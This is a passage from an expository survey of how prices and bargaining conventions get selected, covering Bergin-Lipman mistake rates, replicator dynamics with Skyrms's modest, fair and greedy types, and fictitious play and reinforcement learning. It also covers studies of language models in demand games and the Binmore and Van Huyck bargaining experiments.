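That conclusion extrapolates from the pattern of mistakes, and not all the sessions ended there. Three settled on the Nash contract, one on the egalitarian contract, and one on a contract that was both the Kalai-Smorodinsky and the Logit solution. The paper rightly says that these are first conventions, which depend on luck, and that testing long-run norms would take far longer than a laboratory session. In all three pilot sessions where participants could see the other side's payoffs, the group reached the egalitarian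 contract within a few periods. Participants may well have brought that norm with them, in which case we can learn about existing customs from the pilots but little about the mechanism.

### Whether the sensitivity counts against the approach

James Bergin and Barton Lipman proved in 1996 that if the rate of mistakes can differ from one convention to another, a suitable choice of rates makes any strict equilibrium the long-run outcome. In the two-price example with k = 0.8 and samples of 100, it takes 29 mistakes to leave 0.6 and 45 to leave 0.2, so 0.2 is the long-run outcome. But if traders are more careful at 0.6, and make mistakes there with probability ε² instead of ε, leaving 0.6 is as hard as making 58 ordinary mistakes, and 0.6 becomes the long-run outcome. Agastya acknowledges that the double-auction result does not hold when mistake rates vary in this way.

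A critic can therefore say that the mechanism only moves the indeterminacy from the price to the rule for mistakes, because the theorist must choose that rule and it implies a price. This is a fair objection to any claim that rare mistakes by themselves select the Nash solution.

The theorem is less damaging to the approach as an empirical theory. An appeal to rationality gave no reason to prefer one price to another and left nothing useful to measure. Here the selected price depends on who departs from the custom, in which direction, and how much less often they do so when more is at stake. These are facts about people, and the experiment shows that at least some of them can be observed. Naidu and colleagues take this view and quote Bergin and Lipman's call for research on which mistakes are reasonable. The results also vary less than the theorem suggests. For the demand game, three of the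 four rules in the table give the Nash solution, and changing the trading rule moves the price much further than most changes in the mistakes do.

The harder problem is that the theory depends on the probabilities of events that almost never happen. To compare two conventions in the contract game, we would have to know how likely half of a population is to depart from the custom at the same time. An experiment can measure how often one person does so, but extending that rate to half a population requires assuming that people err independently, which strikes and lockouts plainly contradict. The participants in Hong Kong departed from best reply about 7% of the time, and at that rate the ranking of conventions derived for extremely rare mistakes need not describe how a market behaves.

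The effect of k may be easier to test, because the test does not require identifying the exact long-run price. Agastya's model predicts that if two groups of traders start from the same customary price and one trades under a higher k, that group's price will fall more often than it rises. A small step down takes only a modest number of mistakes when the money unit is small, so the drift could appear within a feasible number of meetings. If sellers instead gained from a higher k, even after a long time at a settled price, that would be good evidence against all models in which people give way when they lose little by doing so.

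## Selection by evolution in large populations

The traders in the last two sections work out a best reply to past prices. In another family of models, people follow a simpler rule. Each person keeps making the same demand, except that occasionally someone switches to the demand of a person who is doing better. Copying can lead to an even split without rare mistakes, but only if the same people take both sides of the bargain, and even then only from some starting points.

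### Copying success

The usual model of copying is the replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978 to describe natural selection. Let x be the share of a population that makes a certain demand, U the average payoff of those people, and Ū the average payoff of everyone. Then

rate of change of x = x × (U − Ū).

A demand becomes more common if it earns more than the average and less common if it earns less. In biology the payoff is the number of offspring, but it can also be money, because several models in which people imitate each other lead to the same equation, as Skyrms notes in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*.

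Evolutionary stability, an idea from John Maynard Smith and George Price, is a simpler test. A demand is evolutionarily stable if, when almost everyone makes it, any small group making a different demand earns less on average than the rest.

### When buyers and sellers are separate groups

Suppose sellers meet only buyers and everyone names the same price. Since every common price is a strict equilibrium, a few traders who name a different price earn less than the others on their side, so nobody copies them.

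Every common price is therefore stable, and a market stays at whichever one its history led to. Only a large disturbance can move it. In Nash's demand game, for example, sellers who ask 0.4 in a market at 0.3 earn more than sellers who ask 0.3 only if more than three quarters of buyers bid 0.4.

### When anyone may meet anyone

Now suppose there is one population, and each person makes the same demand in every meeting. Someone who demands 2/3 asks 2/3 as a seller and bids 1/3 as a buyer. Half is then the only evolutionarily stable demand:

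- If everyone demands less than half, say 0.4, a newcomer who demands 0.6 always gets it and earns more than the rest.
- If everyone demands more than half, nobody ever agrees. A newcomer who demands little enough earns something, while the others get nothing from each other.
- If everyone demands half, a newcomer who demands more gets nothing, and one who demands less gets less.

The result depends on people making the same demand in both roles. If everyone could follow a rule such as "ask 0.7 when selling and bid 0.7 when buying", a newcomer who departed from it in either role would lose, so every price would be stable again. The argument for an even split therefore fits two people who find some money on the street better than it fits a lamp sale, where each side knows its role. In Young's model, people who switch between the roles reach an even split without this assumption.

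### A population with three demands

Even without roles, a population may fail to reach the even split. Skyrms studies one in which modest people demand 1/3, fair people 1/2 and greedy people 2/3. The table shows what each type earns in Nash's demand game.

| | Meets modest | Meets fair | Meets greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Greedy (2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

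If a third of the population makes each demand, modest and fair people earn 1/3 on average and greedy people earn 2/9. As the greedy decline, fair people meet fewer of them and begin to earn more than the modest. This keeps the modest from becoming a majority, without which the greedy cannot recover, so the whole population ends up demanding half.

If the population starts with 60% modest, 30% greedy and 10% fair, the greedy earn 0.4, more than anyone else. They spread until half the population is modest and half is greedy. A greedy person then gets 2/3 in half of all meetings and so averages 1/3, the same as a modest person. A newcomer who demands 1/2 succeeds only against the modest and earns 1/4, so that demand dies out.

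This mixture has the same proportions as a mixed equilibrium, but each person always makes the same demand. If the greedy become slightly more than half of the population, they earn less than 1/3 and become less common again. With separate groups of buyers and sellers, the same mixture would be unstable. If slightly more than half the sellers were greedy, buyers would earn more by being modest. As modest buyers became more common, sellers would earn more by being greedy. In the end, all the sellers would ask 2/3 and all the buyers would pay it.

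Other pairs of demands that add up to 1 also form stable mixtures. If the smaller demand is d, a fraction d/(1 − d) of the population demands d, and everyone earns d on average. With demands of 0.4 and 0.6, for example, two thirds of the population demands 0.4. A newcomer who demands half earns d/(2(1 − d)), which is less than d whenever d is below 1/2.

Sharing the unclaimed money, as in the price-naming game, does not remove these mixtures. People who are equally likely to buy or sell get half of any unclaimed money on average, whatever k is. In the three-demand example, the mixture then becomes two thirds modest and one third greedy. Everyone in it earns 4/9 on average, more than the 7/18 a newcomer who demands half would earn.

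### How often the even split wins

Both outcomes are stable, so which one the population reaches depends on where it starts. Skyrms shows that it always reaches the even split if more than 70% of people are fair at the start. Fair people then earn at least 0.35, modest people earn 1/3, and greedy people earn at most 0.2. Since fair people earn the most, their share grows and they continue to earn the most. The argument holds for any process in which the demand with the highest payoff spreads, not only for the replicator equation.

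We can count how many starting points lead to each outcome, a set called the outcome's basin of attraction. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, simulated the division of ten dimes from 100,000 random starting points, using a version of the replicator equation that proceeds in generations. The population reached the even split in 62,209 runs. Another 27,469 ended in a mixture of people who demanded four dimes and people who demanded six, and 8,801 in a mixture of three and seven. More unequal mixtures were rare. When the dollar was divided into quarters or pennies, the population still reached the even split in 57% to 63% of runs.

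These shares are probabilities only if every starting mixture is equally likely. A real population's starting point depends on earlier customs, which could make either outcome more likely than the simulations suggest.

Occasional experiments would eventually move a population out of an unequal mixture, as rare mistakes do in Young's model, but Alexander and Skyrms doubt that this explains much. In a population of 10,000 split between people who demand four dimes and people who demand six, 1,334 of those who demand six would have to switch to five at the same time. About 3,333 people demand six, so if each had a 1% chance of experimenting, only about 33 would experiment at once.

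### Meeting people like oneself

So far, people have met at random. Skyrms instead supposes that each person has a chance e of meeting someone who makes the same demand, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. This helps fair people most, since two fair people earn 1/2 each when they meet, while two greedy people earn nothing.

When e = 1/5, greedy people meet modest ones less often, so the two earn the same only when 5/8 of the population is modest. A newcomer who demands half meets another fair person 1/5 of the time and a modest one 1/2 of the time, earning 0.35 on average. Everyone else earns 1/3, so the fair demand spreads. By the same calculation, fair newcomers can enter the mixture whenever e is above 1/6. Skyrms finds that when e = 1/5, every starting point with some people of each kind leads to the even split.

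D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, reproduced Skyrms's results in a finite population and then asked who would want to meet their own kind more often. Fair people would, but modest people earn 1/3 from anyone and have no reason to care, and greedy people would rather avoid each other. When only the fair sought out their own kind, the unequal mixture became stable again, because by the formula above a fair newcomer to the half-and-half mixture earns 0.3, less than the 1/3 that modest people earn.

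When the greedy also avoided each other to the same degree, the basin of the unequal mixture grew by about 67%. It grew by about another 13% when being choosy about partners lowered payoffs. D'Arms and colleagues accept that children who learn a custom from the same elders may later bargain with each other, so that like would meet like. They find this much less plausible for adults who choose their demands by thinking about payoffs.

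Living near each other is a less arbitrary reason for such meetings. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 people on a square grid, where each played against the eight nearest neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. The table compares this with a version in which each person got eight new random partners every generation, and with the earlier replicator simulation.

| Final state | Replicator equation | Random partners | Fixed neighbours |
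|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone demands 5 | 62.2% | 68.3% | 99.7% |
| Mixture of 4 and 6 | 27.5% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Mixture of 3 and 7 | 8.8% | 5.5% | 0% |
| More unequal mixtures | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |

Copying the best performer made little difference by itself, since with random partners it gave results close to those of the replicator equation. The difference came from fixed neighbours, which also made the process faster. The even split took over in about 16 generations on average, while the replicator equation took about 46 to settle.

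The payoffs along the edge of a fair patch explain this. Suppose a block of people who demand five borders a region where everyone demands four except one person at the border, who demands six.

1. A fair person one row behind the border has eight fair neighbours and earns 40.
2. The greedy person has five modest neighbours and three fair ones, and earns 30.
3. The fair person directly opposite the greedy one has five fair neighbours, two modest and one greedy, and earns 35.
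4. The modest people earn 32 each, because their demand is always met.

Nobody in the fair block copies the greedy person, because people further inside it earn more. The people just across the border see fair neighbours earning more than they do, so they switch and the block grows. A more extreme demand can spread briefly. A person who demands nine and has five neighbours who demand one earns 45, so all the neighbours copy that demand. But people who demand nine then meet mostly each other and earn little, so the demand dies out again.

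An even split can spread from a small number of fair people. In an earlier set of runs, the few populations that missed the even split had all started with fewer than 17 fair people out of 10,000. When Alexander and Skyrms started with no fair people but let people occasionally try the fair demand by chance, a small clump of fair people grew until it covered the grid. This is the strongest evolutionary argument for an even split, but it assumes that people bargain on equal terms, see what their neighbours earn, and do not distinguish between buying and selling.

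### Unequal parties

When the two sides differ, we need separate populations again, and we compare the stable prices by the share of starting points each attracts. Suppose the demand game allows only two prices, 1/3 and 2/3. If both sides are risk-neutral, the two prices are symmetric, so each attracts half of the starting points.

If the buyers have the square-root utility from earlier sections, a seller still does better asking 2/3 when more than half of the buyers will pay it. But a buyer now does better accepting 2/3 once 29% of sellers ask for it, instead of 50%, because buyers are more afraid of losing the sale. Solving the replicator equations for both groups shows that about 66% of starting points lead to 2/3, which is also the Nash price for these traders.

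The Nash price therefore has an advantage here, but a third of starting points still lead to the other price. The Nash price's share also depends on how quickly each group adjusts. It approaches 71% if buyers copy each other much faster than sellers do, and 50% if they copy much more slowly. Since the replicator equation makes speed depend on the size of utility differences, even changing the units of the buyers' utility would change the result.

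Justin Bruner's 2021 article on Nash bargaining and evolution in *Philosophy of Science* applies these two-population dynamics to parties whose payoffs differ if they fail to agree. One of its cases, described in Volkov's *A Morality Evolutionary Game Theory Can Model* (2026), comes from the philosopher Richard Braithwaite. Two musicians, Matthew and Luke, live within earshot, and each would rather play while the other is silent. If Matthew plays alone, he gets 4 and Luke gets 3. If Luke plays alone, Matthew gets 3 and Luke gets 4. If they both play, Matthew gets 0 and Luke gets 1, so a failure to agree is worse for Matthew.

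The gains over that fallback are 4 and 2 if Matthew plays, a product of 8, and 3 and 3 if Luke plays, a product of 9. Any split of the time between them gives a product below 9, so in the Nash solution Matthew never plays. According to Volkov, this is the most likely outcome in Bruner's model. But Bruner studied several versions of the bargaining problem, and the Nash solution did best in only some of them.

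*Evolutionary bargaining games* (1991), a discussion paper from Lincoln University in New Zealand, identifies conditions under which all the equilibria of the demand game approach the Nash solution as random disturbances become negligible. It gives two evolutionary models that meet these conditions. Simulations of the replicator dynamics also supported the Nash solution.

Nash's smoothing shows how noise could have this effect. At an unequal division, the side with the smaller share gains by demanding slightly more, and the side with the larger share gains by demanding slightly less. Others in each group copy those who do, so the price moves towards the middle if both groups are risk-neutral. As with the earlier error models, this requires the noise to affect both sides equally.

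### People who adapt to the other side

The agents in these models make the same demand whoever they meet. Ellingsen (1997), in *The Evolution of Bargaining Behavior*, lets agents recognise each other's strategies. Obstinate agents make a fixed demand, and sophisticated agents adapt to what they expect the other to do. When the size of the pie is certain, obstinate agents who insist on at least half do best, and the only outcome is an even split.

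When the size of the pie is uncertain enough, sophisticated agents also survive, presumably because someone who insists on a fixed amount loses the deal whenever the pie is small. But an agent who gives way makes it profitable for others to be greedy. Ellingsen's 1995 working paper of the same title concludes that some bargaining will then end in conflict.

Poulsen (2003), in *On the evolutionary stability of 'tough' bargaining behaviour*, finds that tough bargaining can also survive in a two-stage demand game, and that it may waste almost all the surplus. In the ultimatum game, where a proposer makes an offer that a responder can only accept or reject, tough behaviour dies out unless the proposer can see in advance that the responder is committed to rejecting low offers.

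Khan (2018), in *Evolutionary stability of behavioural rules in bargaining*, lets rules for choosing demands compete, rather than the demands themselves. Each person looks at a sample of the previous period's demands and responds according to a rule, such as imitation or best reply. The only restriction on the rules is that if everyone in the sample demanded x, the person must demand either x or 1 − x.

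The only state that survives every possible newcomer is the one in which everyone demands half. A newcomer with another rule sees only demands of half, so it must also demand half. It then earns as much as everyone else, so the old rules do not drive it out, but it cannot gain on them. If everyone demanded 0.4, a newcomer whose rule was to take the remainder would earn 0.6.

Khan's test also rejects the mixtures of modest and greedy people, but only under a strict definition of stability. If one greedy person becomes modest, the remaining greedy people earn slightly more than the modest, and Khan's definition counts a mixture as unstable when the incumbents' earnings become unequal. Under the replicator equation, the greedy would increase a little and restore the balance. Khan therefore gives a good reason to expect an even split among people whose rules respond to precedent, but does not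 show that a population of modest and greedy people would leave its mixture.

### Whether these models explain fairness

Skyrms wrote in *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) that the bargaining model might be the beginning of an explanation of our concept of justice. Kitcher objected in *Games Social Animals Play* (1999) that the model explains at most why people behave in ways we call just. In a population of fair bargainers, a greedy newcomer earns less and dies out, but the model gives the others no reason to resent the newcomer's greed more than any other conflict of interest.

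D'Arms (2000) argues in *When evolutionary game theory explains morality, what does it explain?* that on one plausible view morality consists partly of sanctions, and that Skyrms's model doesn't meet this view's constraints. If demanding too much only costs people money, recognising the loss should be enough to stop them, and they would have no need for guilt. Volkov reports that the philosopher Jason Alexander came to doubt that any model of this kind could do better. Such a model can show people acting as if they were punishing someone, but we want to know why they really punish.

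Skyrms replies that the claim was meant to be modest. Harms and Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution of Moral Norms*, divide the explanation into stages. The first explains behaviour that agrees with a norm, the next explains people's willingness to enforce the norm even when doing so leaves them worse off, and the last explains the language of moral judgement. Game theorists have mostly worked on the first stage, and their critics in ethics on the last.

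This answers the charge that the models fail to explain the concept of fairness, because they need not do so alone, but it does less to show that the remaining stages can be completed. Volkov tries to fill part of this gap by treating an emotion as a disposition that turns one kind of behaviour into another. Anger, for example, turns unfair treatment into an urge to correct the person responsible. A model can then include people with and without this disposition. Volkov presents this as a counterexample to the claim that no interesting notion of morality can be modelled, not as a defence of a particular moral theory.

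Volkov notes that these models are meant to explain moral practice, not to revise it. None of them is meant to show that people ought to divide things evenly. Showing that fairness has authority beyond what people enforce would take a separate argument.

Kitcher's other objection, which matters more for predicting prices, is that few of our ancestors' conflicts were between equals, and no referee took away the goods when two demands added up to too much. Kitcher expects that weaker animals formed alliances, and that onlookers remembered how each one behaved. A weak animal might then do well by accepting small shares, because others would choose it as a partner more often. Skyrms (1999), in *Reply to critics*, maintains that the bargaining game has quite general significance for social exchange. D'Arms and colleagues allow that it may describe people who must agree on shares before they can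 work together, but such people usually know each other and can choose their partners.

Resentment matters even if we only want to predict behaviour, because it can also change the price. Harms and Skyrms point out that people in ultimatum experiments often give up money to reject an offer they consider greedy, and that proposers who expect this make larger offers. If buyers refuse a high price out of anger, the sellers who ask for it earn less than they do in these models' payoff tables, and a different price may spread.

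## What individual learners do: algorithms and laboratory subjects

Traders in a large population seldom meet the same partner twice, but two traders who deal with each other repeatedly can learn about each other directly. The price they settle on depends on their opening offers and on how each of them learns. If they are people, it also depends on their prior ideas about sensible prices.

### Two traders who keep count

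In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each trader assumes that the other will keep naming prices with the same frequencies as before, and names the best reply to those frequencies. Unlike Young's traders, who look at a sample of a market's record and sometimes make mistakes, these two traders use their whole record and make none.

Suppose k = 1/2, and the seller opens by asking 0.70 while the buyer bids 0.20.

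| Round | Ask | Bid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | No sale |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 | Sale at 0.45 |
| 3 and later | 0.70 | 0.70 | Sale at 0.70 |

In round 2 each replies to the other's opening price, so the seller asks 0.20 and the buyer bids 0.70. By round 3 the seller has seen one bid of 0.20 and one of 0.70. Asking 0.20 would have earned her 0.325 on average and asking 0.70 would have earned 0.35, so she goes back to 0.70. The buyer has seen the same two prices as asks. Bidding 0.70 would have earned him 0.425 on average and bidding 0.20 would have earned 0.40, so he keeps bidding 0.70. Each later sale at 0.70 reinforces both choices.

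If the buyer opens at 0.45 instead, both give way in rounds 2, 3 and 4 and trade at 0.575. In round 5 the buyer does slightly better by returning to his opening bid (0.413 against 0.394), while the seller still does better by asking 0.45 (0.544 against 0.525), so the price is 0.45 from then on. With the lower opening bid, the buyer would have paid 0.25 more on every later purchase.

Both runs follow a general rule. The seller's best ask always equals a bid she has seen, and the buyer's best bid equals an ask the buyer has seen, so they only ever name the two opening prices, L and H, where L is the lower. After a failed opening and n rounds in which both give way, the seller returns to H when n(H − L)/2 exceeds L, and the buyer returns to L when n(H − L)/2 exceeds 1 − H. The seller's condition is easier to meet if L + H is less than 1. Sometimes both return in the same round and lose a sale,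 but the pair ends at whichever opening price is nearer to 0.5, which is the risk-dominant one, as in the two-price market of an earlier section. Any price between the valuations can still be the final one, because the outcome depends on the openings. Openings of 0.90 and 0.80, for example, lead to 0.80.

If the opening prices are equally far from 0.5, say 0.70 and 0.30, the traders switch at the same time. Both hold out in rounds 1 and 4, and both give way in rounds 2, 3 and 5. In round 6 each is indifferent. If one then holds out while the other gives way, the price is settled. If they always break such ties in the same way, they give way together 60% of the time and hold out together 40% of the time. Each trader then holds out as often as in the mixed equilibrium on these two prices, but because they do so at the same time, the pair loses 40% of its sales instead of 16%, and each side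 averages 0.30 instead of 0.42.

Convergence theorems for fictitious play usually concern average behaviour, so by that standard this unhappy pair would count as a success. *Learning with Minimal Information in Continuous Games* (Bervoets, Bravo and Faure, 2018) reports that economists have proved convergence for two-player zero-sum games, for games in which one player has only two choices, and for potential games, in which a single function tracks each player's gain from changing their choice. Lloyd Shapley showed in 1964 that fictitious play can fail to converge when each player has three choices.

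A long record also makes a settled price hard to move by accident, but a trader can still move it on purpose. Suppose the pair has traded 1,200 times at 0.70 and the buyer starts to bid 0.60. The seller gives in after about 100 failed sales. The buyer has lost 30 by then and saves 0.1 on each later purchase, so he recovers his loss after 300 more. In a large market, most of that benefit would have gone to other buyers, but with only two parties he keeps all of it, so a patient trader has good reason not to follow the rule.

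### Learning from one's own payoffs

Fictitious play requires the traders to see each other's prices. A trader who learns by reinforcement needs only a record of her own gains, and names a price more often if she has gained more from it. In a common version, every price starts with a score of 1. The trader picks each price with a probability proportional to its score, then adds her gain from the round to the score of the price she picked.

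Suppose the possible prices are 0.3 and 0.7, and both traders name 0.7 first. The seller's score for 0.7 rises to 1.7 and the buyer's to 1.3, so her chance of naming it again rises from 50% to 63% and his to 57%. If both had named 0.3 first, his chance of repeating the price would have risen more than hers. A failed sale changes no scores. An early sale at either price makes another sale at that price more likely, so luck plays a large part in which price becomes the habit.

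Much less is proved about such learners. Bervoets and colleagues note that economists have studied reinforcement mostly in games with two choices each and in some other two-player games, and that nobody knows whether it reaches Nash equilibria more generally. Results are also limited for Q-learning, in which each player keeps a running estimate of what every action is worth. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) reviews the results for players who learn this way with no information about each other. Convergence to an equilibrium has been proved only for two-player zero-sum games and for two-player partnership games (in which both players always get the same payoff) with countably many equilibria. The price-naming game is neither, because the traders share an interest in a sale but disagree about the price.

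Bervoets and colleagues designed a rule for choices that can take any value, such as a price or an amount of effort. It works in two steps:

1. Each player raises or lowers their action by a small random amount and sees how their payoff changes.
2. If the payoff rose, they move further in that direction, and if it fell, they move the other way. The move is larger when the change in payoff was larger, and smaller when the action is close to zero.

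The players don't need to know the payoff functions or even that they are in a game. If the equilibria are isolated points, play has a positive probability of settling on a stable one, and in a broad class of games that includes all potential games, it is guaranteed to settle on some equilibrium. That equilibrium is guaranteed to be stable if the game also meets a condition on which players affect each other.

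The guarantee is weaker when there is a continuum of equilibria. In the same broad class, play still approaches the set of points where the rule no longer changes anyone's behavior, but the theorem doesn't rule out the unstable points or identify where in the set play will end. For a price, such a result would show only that the traders will end up somewhere between the two valuations.

Even that much does not carry over to the price-naming game, because the proofs assume that payoffs change smoothly. When both traders name 0.60, a seller who tries 0.61 loses the whole 0.60, while a seller who tries 0.59 loses only 0.005. The estimated slope is therefore very steep on one side and slight on the other, and the size of her next move depends mostly on which direction she happened to try. The rule needs something like the blurred boundary that Nash introduced.

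### Gradient learning with private valuations

Bichler, Kohring and colleagues (2022), in *Learning equilibrium in bilateral bargaining games*, applied gradient learning to the double auction with k = 1/2 and equally likely private valuations, which also has a continuum of equilibria. The learners had to find a strategy that set a bid or an ask for every possible valuation.

They compared two algorithms. Neural Pseudogradient Ascent gives each trader a neural network that turns a valuation into a price. At each step, the algorithm creates many versions of a network by adding random noise to its parameters, tests each version in a large batch of simulated games against the current opponent, and shifts the parameters towards the versions that did better. Averaging over many games smooths out the jump in payoff between sale and no sale. Simultaneous Online Dual Averaging divides valuations and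 prices into a grid and uses exact gradients to adjust the probability of each price for each valuation.

The networks began with truthful prices, each trader naming their own valuation, and trained for 2,000 steps. In all ten runs, they came close to the linear equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, in which prices rise in a straight line with valuations. The learned prices differed from the equilibrium prices by about 0.008 on average. This equilibrium has the highest expected gains from trade of all the equilibria, about 84% of what honest traders would achieve.

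When the grid algorithm started near the linear equilibrium, it stayed there. From random starting points it reached staircase-shaped strategies with only a few distinct prices, and the position of the steps varied with the starting point and the size of the learning steps. The single-price equilibria described earlier are staircases with one step. A trader using one of the learned staircases against a partner playing the linear equilibrium would gain about 4% less than by playing the linear equilibrium too.

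The first algorithm's results do not show that learners look for the most efficient equilibrium, because its networks can represent only continuous strategies, which excludes every staircase, and truthful prices were a favourable place to begin. Bichler and colleagues prove convergence to the linear equilibrium only for a simplified case with one neuron per trader, exact gradients and a starting point close enough to that equilibrium. They also show that, in this case, a condition that would guarantee convergence from any starting point fails. Still, the algorithms settled near one of a continuum of equilibria instead of cycling, including with bell-shaped valuations and risk-averse traders. Strongly risk-averse traders reached over 99% of the possible gains.

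### Language models in demand games

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) had 25 language models from seven developers play 38 games, including Nash's demand game. Models usually played ten rounds with the same partner, and the prompt gave the rules, the number of rounds and the full history. Sixteen models, mostly the cheaper ones, played each other in every possible pairing and also played themselves. Nine stronger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, played against fixed strategies.

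When the models played each other, their average demands ranged from 32% to 51% of the sum. Anthropic's models demanded between 32% and 41%, and OpenAI's newest ones demanded more. Two partners who each demand 41% leave 18% unclaimed, so most of these models gave up money that either side could safely have claimed. The error-prone players in the logit model described earlier also demanded less than half on average. The models' willingness to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, which ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%, did not predict how much they demanded.

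*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) used a game with many more equilibria per round. Two players look at disks on a board, and each says who should get every disk. If they agree on a disk, the player they named gets its value. If they disagree, both pay a penalty of 20% of that value. Every way of dividing the disks is an equilibrium, so five disks give 32. GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, played against choices that people had made in an earlier experiment. It missed about as many equilibria and lost about as much money as an agent with a fixed cooperative strategy.

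### Focal points

Disks on a board give players information that the payoffs do not contain, because both can see which player a disk lies nearer to. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people coordinate by looking for an option that stands out, called a focal point, knowing that the other person is looking for one too. He called this looking for a key, and wrote that "any key that is mutually recognised as the key becomes the key". A focal point may stand out through symmetry, custom, a round number or an accident of presentation.

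The evidence for focal points is clearest in pure coordination games, where the players want to reach the same equilibrium but don't care which one. *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a survey, reports that experimenters have replicated Schelling's informal results in these games many times since 1994. Schelling thought that the same suggestive details would also work in bargaining, where the players do care which equilibrium they reach. But a detail that favours one side gives the other a reason to ignore it.

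In Roth's theory of bargaining over lottery tickets, discussed in the section on mixed equilibria, the focal points instead come from the payoffs. They are the division into equal tickets and the division that gives equal expected money. Such a theory needs an independent way to tell which divisions stand out and whether that can change with experience.

### An experiment with four rival solutions

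Binmore, Swierzbinski and colleagues (1993), in *Focal Points and Bargaining*, tested whether they could make a division focal and whether it would remain focal. They recruited 252 students at the University of Michigan for 21 sessions of 12. In each game, two players, I and II, simultaneously claimed lottery tickets. Each ticket added one percentage point to the chance of winning $10 in a draw after every ten games. Paying people in lottery tickets is a standard way to make them behave as if they were risk-neutral.

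The game was not symmetric. Player I could get up to 10 tickets and player II up to 5, and a curved boundary separated the claims that fitted together from those that did not. The experimenters drew the boundary so that four well-known solutions would lie far apart. With player I's tickets first, these were:

- equal gains for both (4.1 and 4.1)
- the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution (6.8 and 3.4)
- the Nash solution (8.4 and 2.9)
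- the utilitarian solution, which has the largest total (9.9 and 2.1).

They also blurred the boundary, as Nash had, so that claims slightly beyond it sometimes succeeded.

Each session began with ten practice games against computer opponents, whose claims moved slowly towards one of the four solutions. The subjects then played 40 games against one another, changing partners every time and taking each role about half the time. Their screens showed the latest claims of all their possible opponents. In most sessions, a marker also showed how many tickets any claim could be expected to earn against those opponents, but five sessions had no marker.

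The table gives the averages, over the sessions of each kind, of the median claims.

| Practice games led towards | Claims at the start of real play | Claims after 40 games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal gains (4.1, 4.1) | 4.75, 3.82 | 6.67, 3.51 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky (6.8, 3.4) | 6.52, 3.32 | 7.62, 3.20 |
| Nash (8.4, 2.9) | 8.00, 2.98 | 8.32, 3.00 |
| Utilitarian (9.9, 2.1) | 8.95, 2.33 | 8.54, 2.84 |
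| Equal gains, no marker | 4.97, 3.85 | 7.28, 3.32 |

After ten games against a computer, subjects started near whichever solution they had been taught, although the utilitarian one was hard to teach and they began to move away from it at once. Play later moved away from both the equal-gains and utilitarian solutions. Everyone took both roles, so over a whole session the utilitarian claims would have given each subject about 6 tickets a game, compared with 4.1 under equal gains. The utilitarian claims still did not last, because a player II who had been getting 2.1 tickets could do better by claiming more.

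The subjects moved as if they were responding to very small differences in payoff. Early in real play, one side or the other could typically have gained about half a ticket, worth 5 cents, by changing its median claim. By the end, the possible gain was about 0.03 of a ticket, or a third of a cent. Even in the practice games, the median claims were closer to the best reply to the computer's claims than to the solution the computer was approaching. Some individuals were much less careful, and at the end of several sessions a tenth of the claims still earned over half a ticket less than they could have. Binmore and colleagues think this variety helped the subjects move along the boundary, because identical simulated players who adjusted step by step moved along it much more slowly.

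If players could claim any amount, the blurred game would have only one equilibrium in which agreement is possible, and it would lie close to the Nash solution. The subjects had to claim multiples of 0.1 of a ticket, which leaves 12 equilibria, from (6.3, 3.6) to (9.3, 2.5). All 21 sessions ended with player I's median claim between 6.35 and 9.30, and where they ended in that range depended on where they started. The five sessions that started at equal gains with the marker finished between 6.35 and 7.20, and the five that started at the utilitarian solution finished between 7.85 and 9.30. Each group moved until nobody had much to gain by moving further.

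The marker could have suggested to people that they ought to optimise. Binmore and colleagues concede this, but offer as a partial answer that claims drifted at least as far in sessions without the marker. They also could not separate the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution from the equilibria because it is one of them, so its survival in some sessions is little evidence for it.

### What the subjects called fair

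After the last game, the experimenters asked the subjects to mark a fair amount for each player. In the five sessions that had started at equal gains with the marker, the median answers gave player I between 5.55 and 7.10 tickets. In the sessions that had started at the utilitarian solution, they gave player I between 7.90 and 9.00. Across all sessions, each additional ticket in the median final claim went with one more ticket in the median "fair" claim, and the final claims accounted for 73% of the variation in the fair ones. Among individual subjects, they accounted for only 14%.

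Because the experimenters assigned the practice treatments, the groups are unlikely to have arrived with different ideas of fairness. More likely, people came to see the customary division as the fair one, though they may also have been justifying what they had just done. Only 35% thought people ought to "play fair" in such a situation, and the rest thought it acceptable to use whatever bargaining power one has.

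### Unequal customs among equals

In *On the Origin of Convention* (1995), Van Huyck, Battalio and colleagues asked whether an unequal division could become customary when the players' positions were identical. In their basic game, two people each chose one of three ways to divide a dollar: 60-40, 50-50 or 40-60. They got those amounts if they chose the same division and nothing if they did not. A second version differed only in that a player who claimed 60 cents and failed to agree still got 30, so claiming 60 became the safe choice.

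At Texas A&M University, 172 students took part in 14 sessions of 45 to 70 rounds, with a new random partner each round. Some sessions had one group of eight people, who had no way to tell the roles apart. Others had two groups of seven, and members of one group always played members of the other.

| Game | Matching | Sessions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe choice | Two groups | 2 | 50-50 from the start |
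| Safe choice | One group | 4 | No custom; nobody chose 50-50 at the end |
| Safe choice | Two groups | 8 | 60-40 in five sessions, no custom in three |

Without the safe choice, equal division became the norm immediately, and all 70 pairs chose it in the last five rounds. With the safe choice, equal division disappeared in 11 of the 12 sessions. The two groups in a session had the same payoffs and differed only in their labels, but in five sessions one group came to claim 60 cents and the other to accept 40. The group that came to claim 60 had usually made the safe choice slightly more often in the first five rounds. In one session the groups made the safe choice 18 and 26 times out of 35, and by the end the second group always claimed 60 and the first usually accepted 40.

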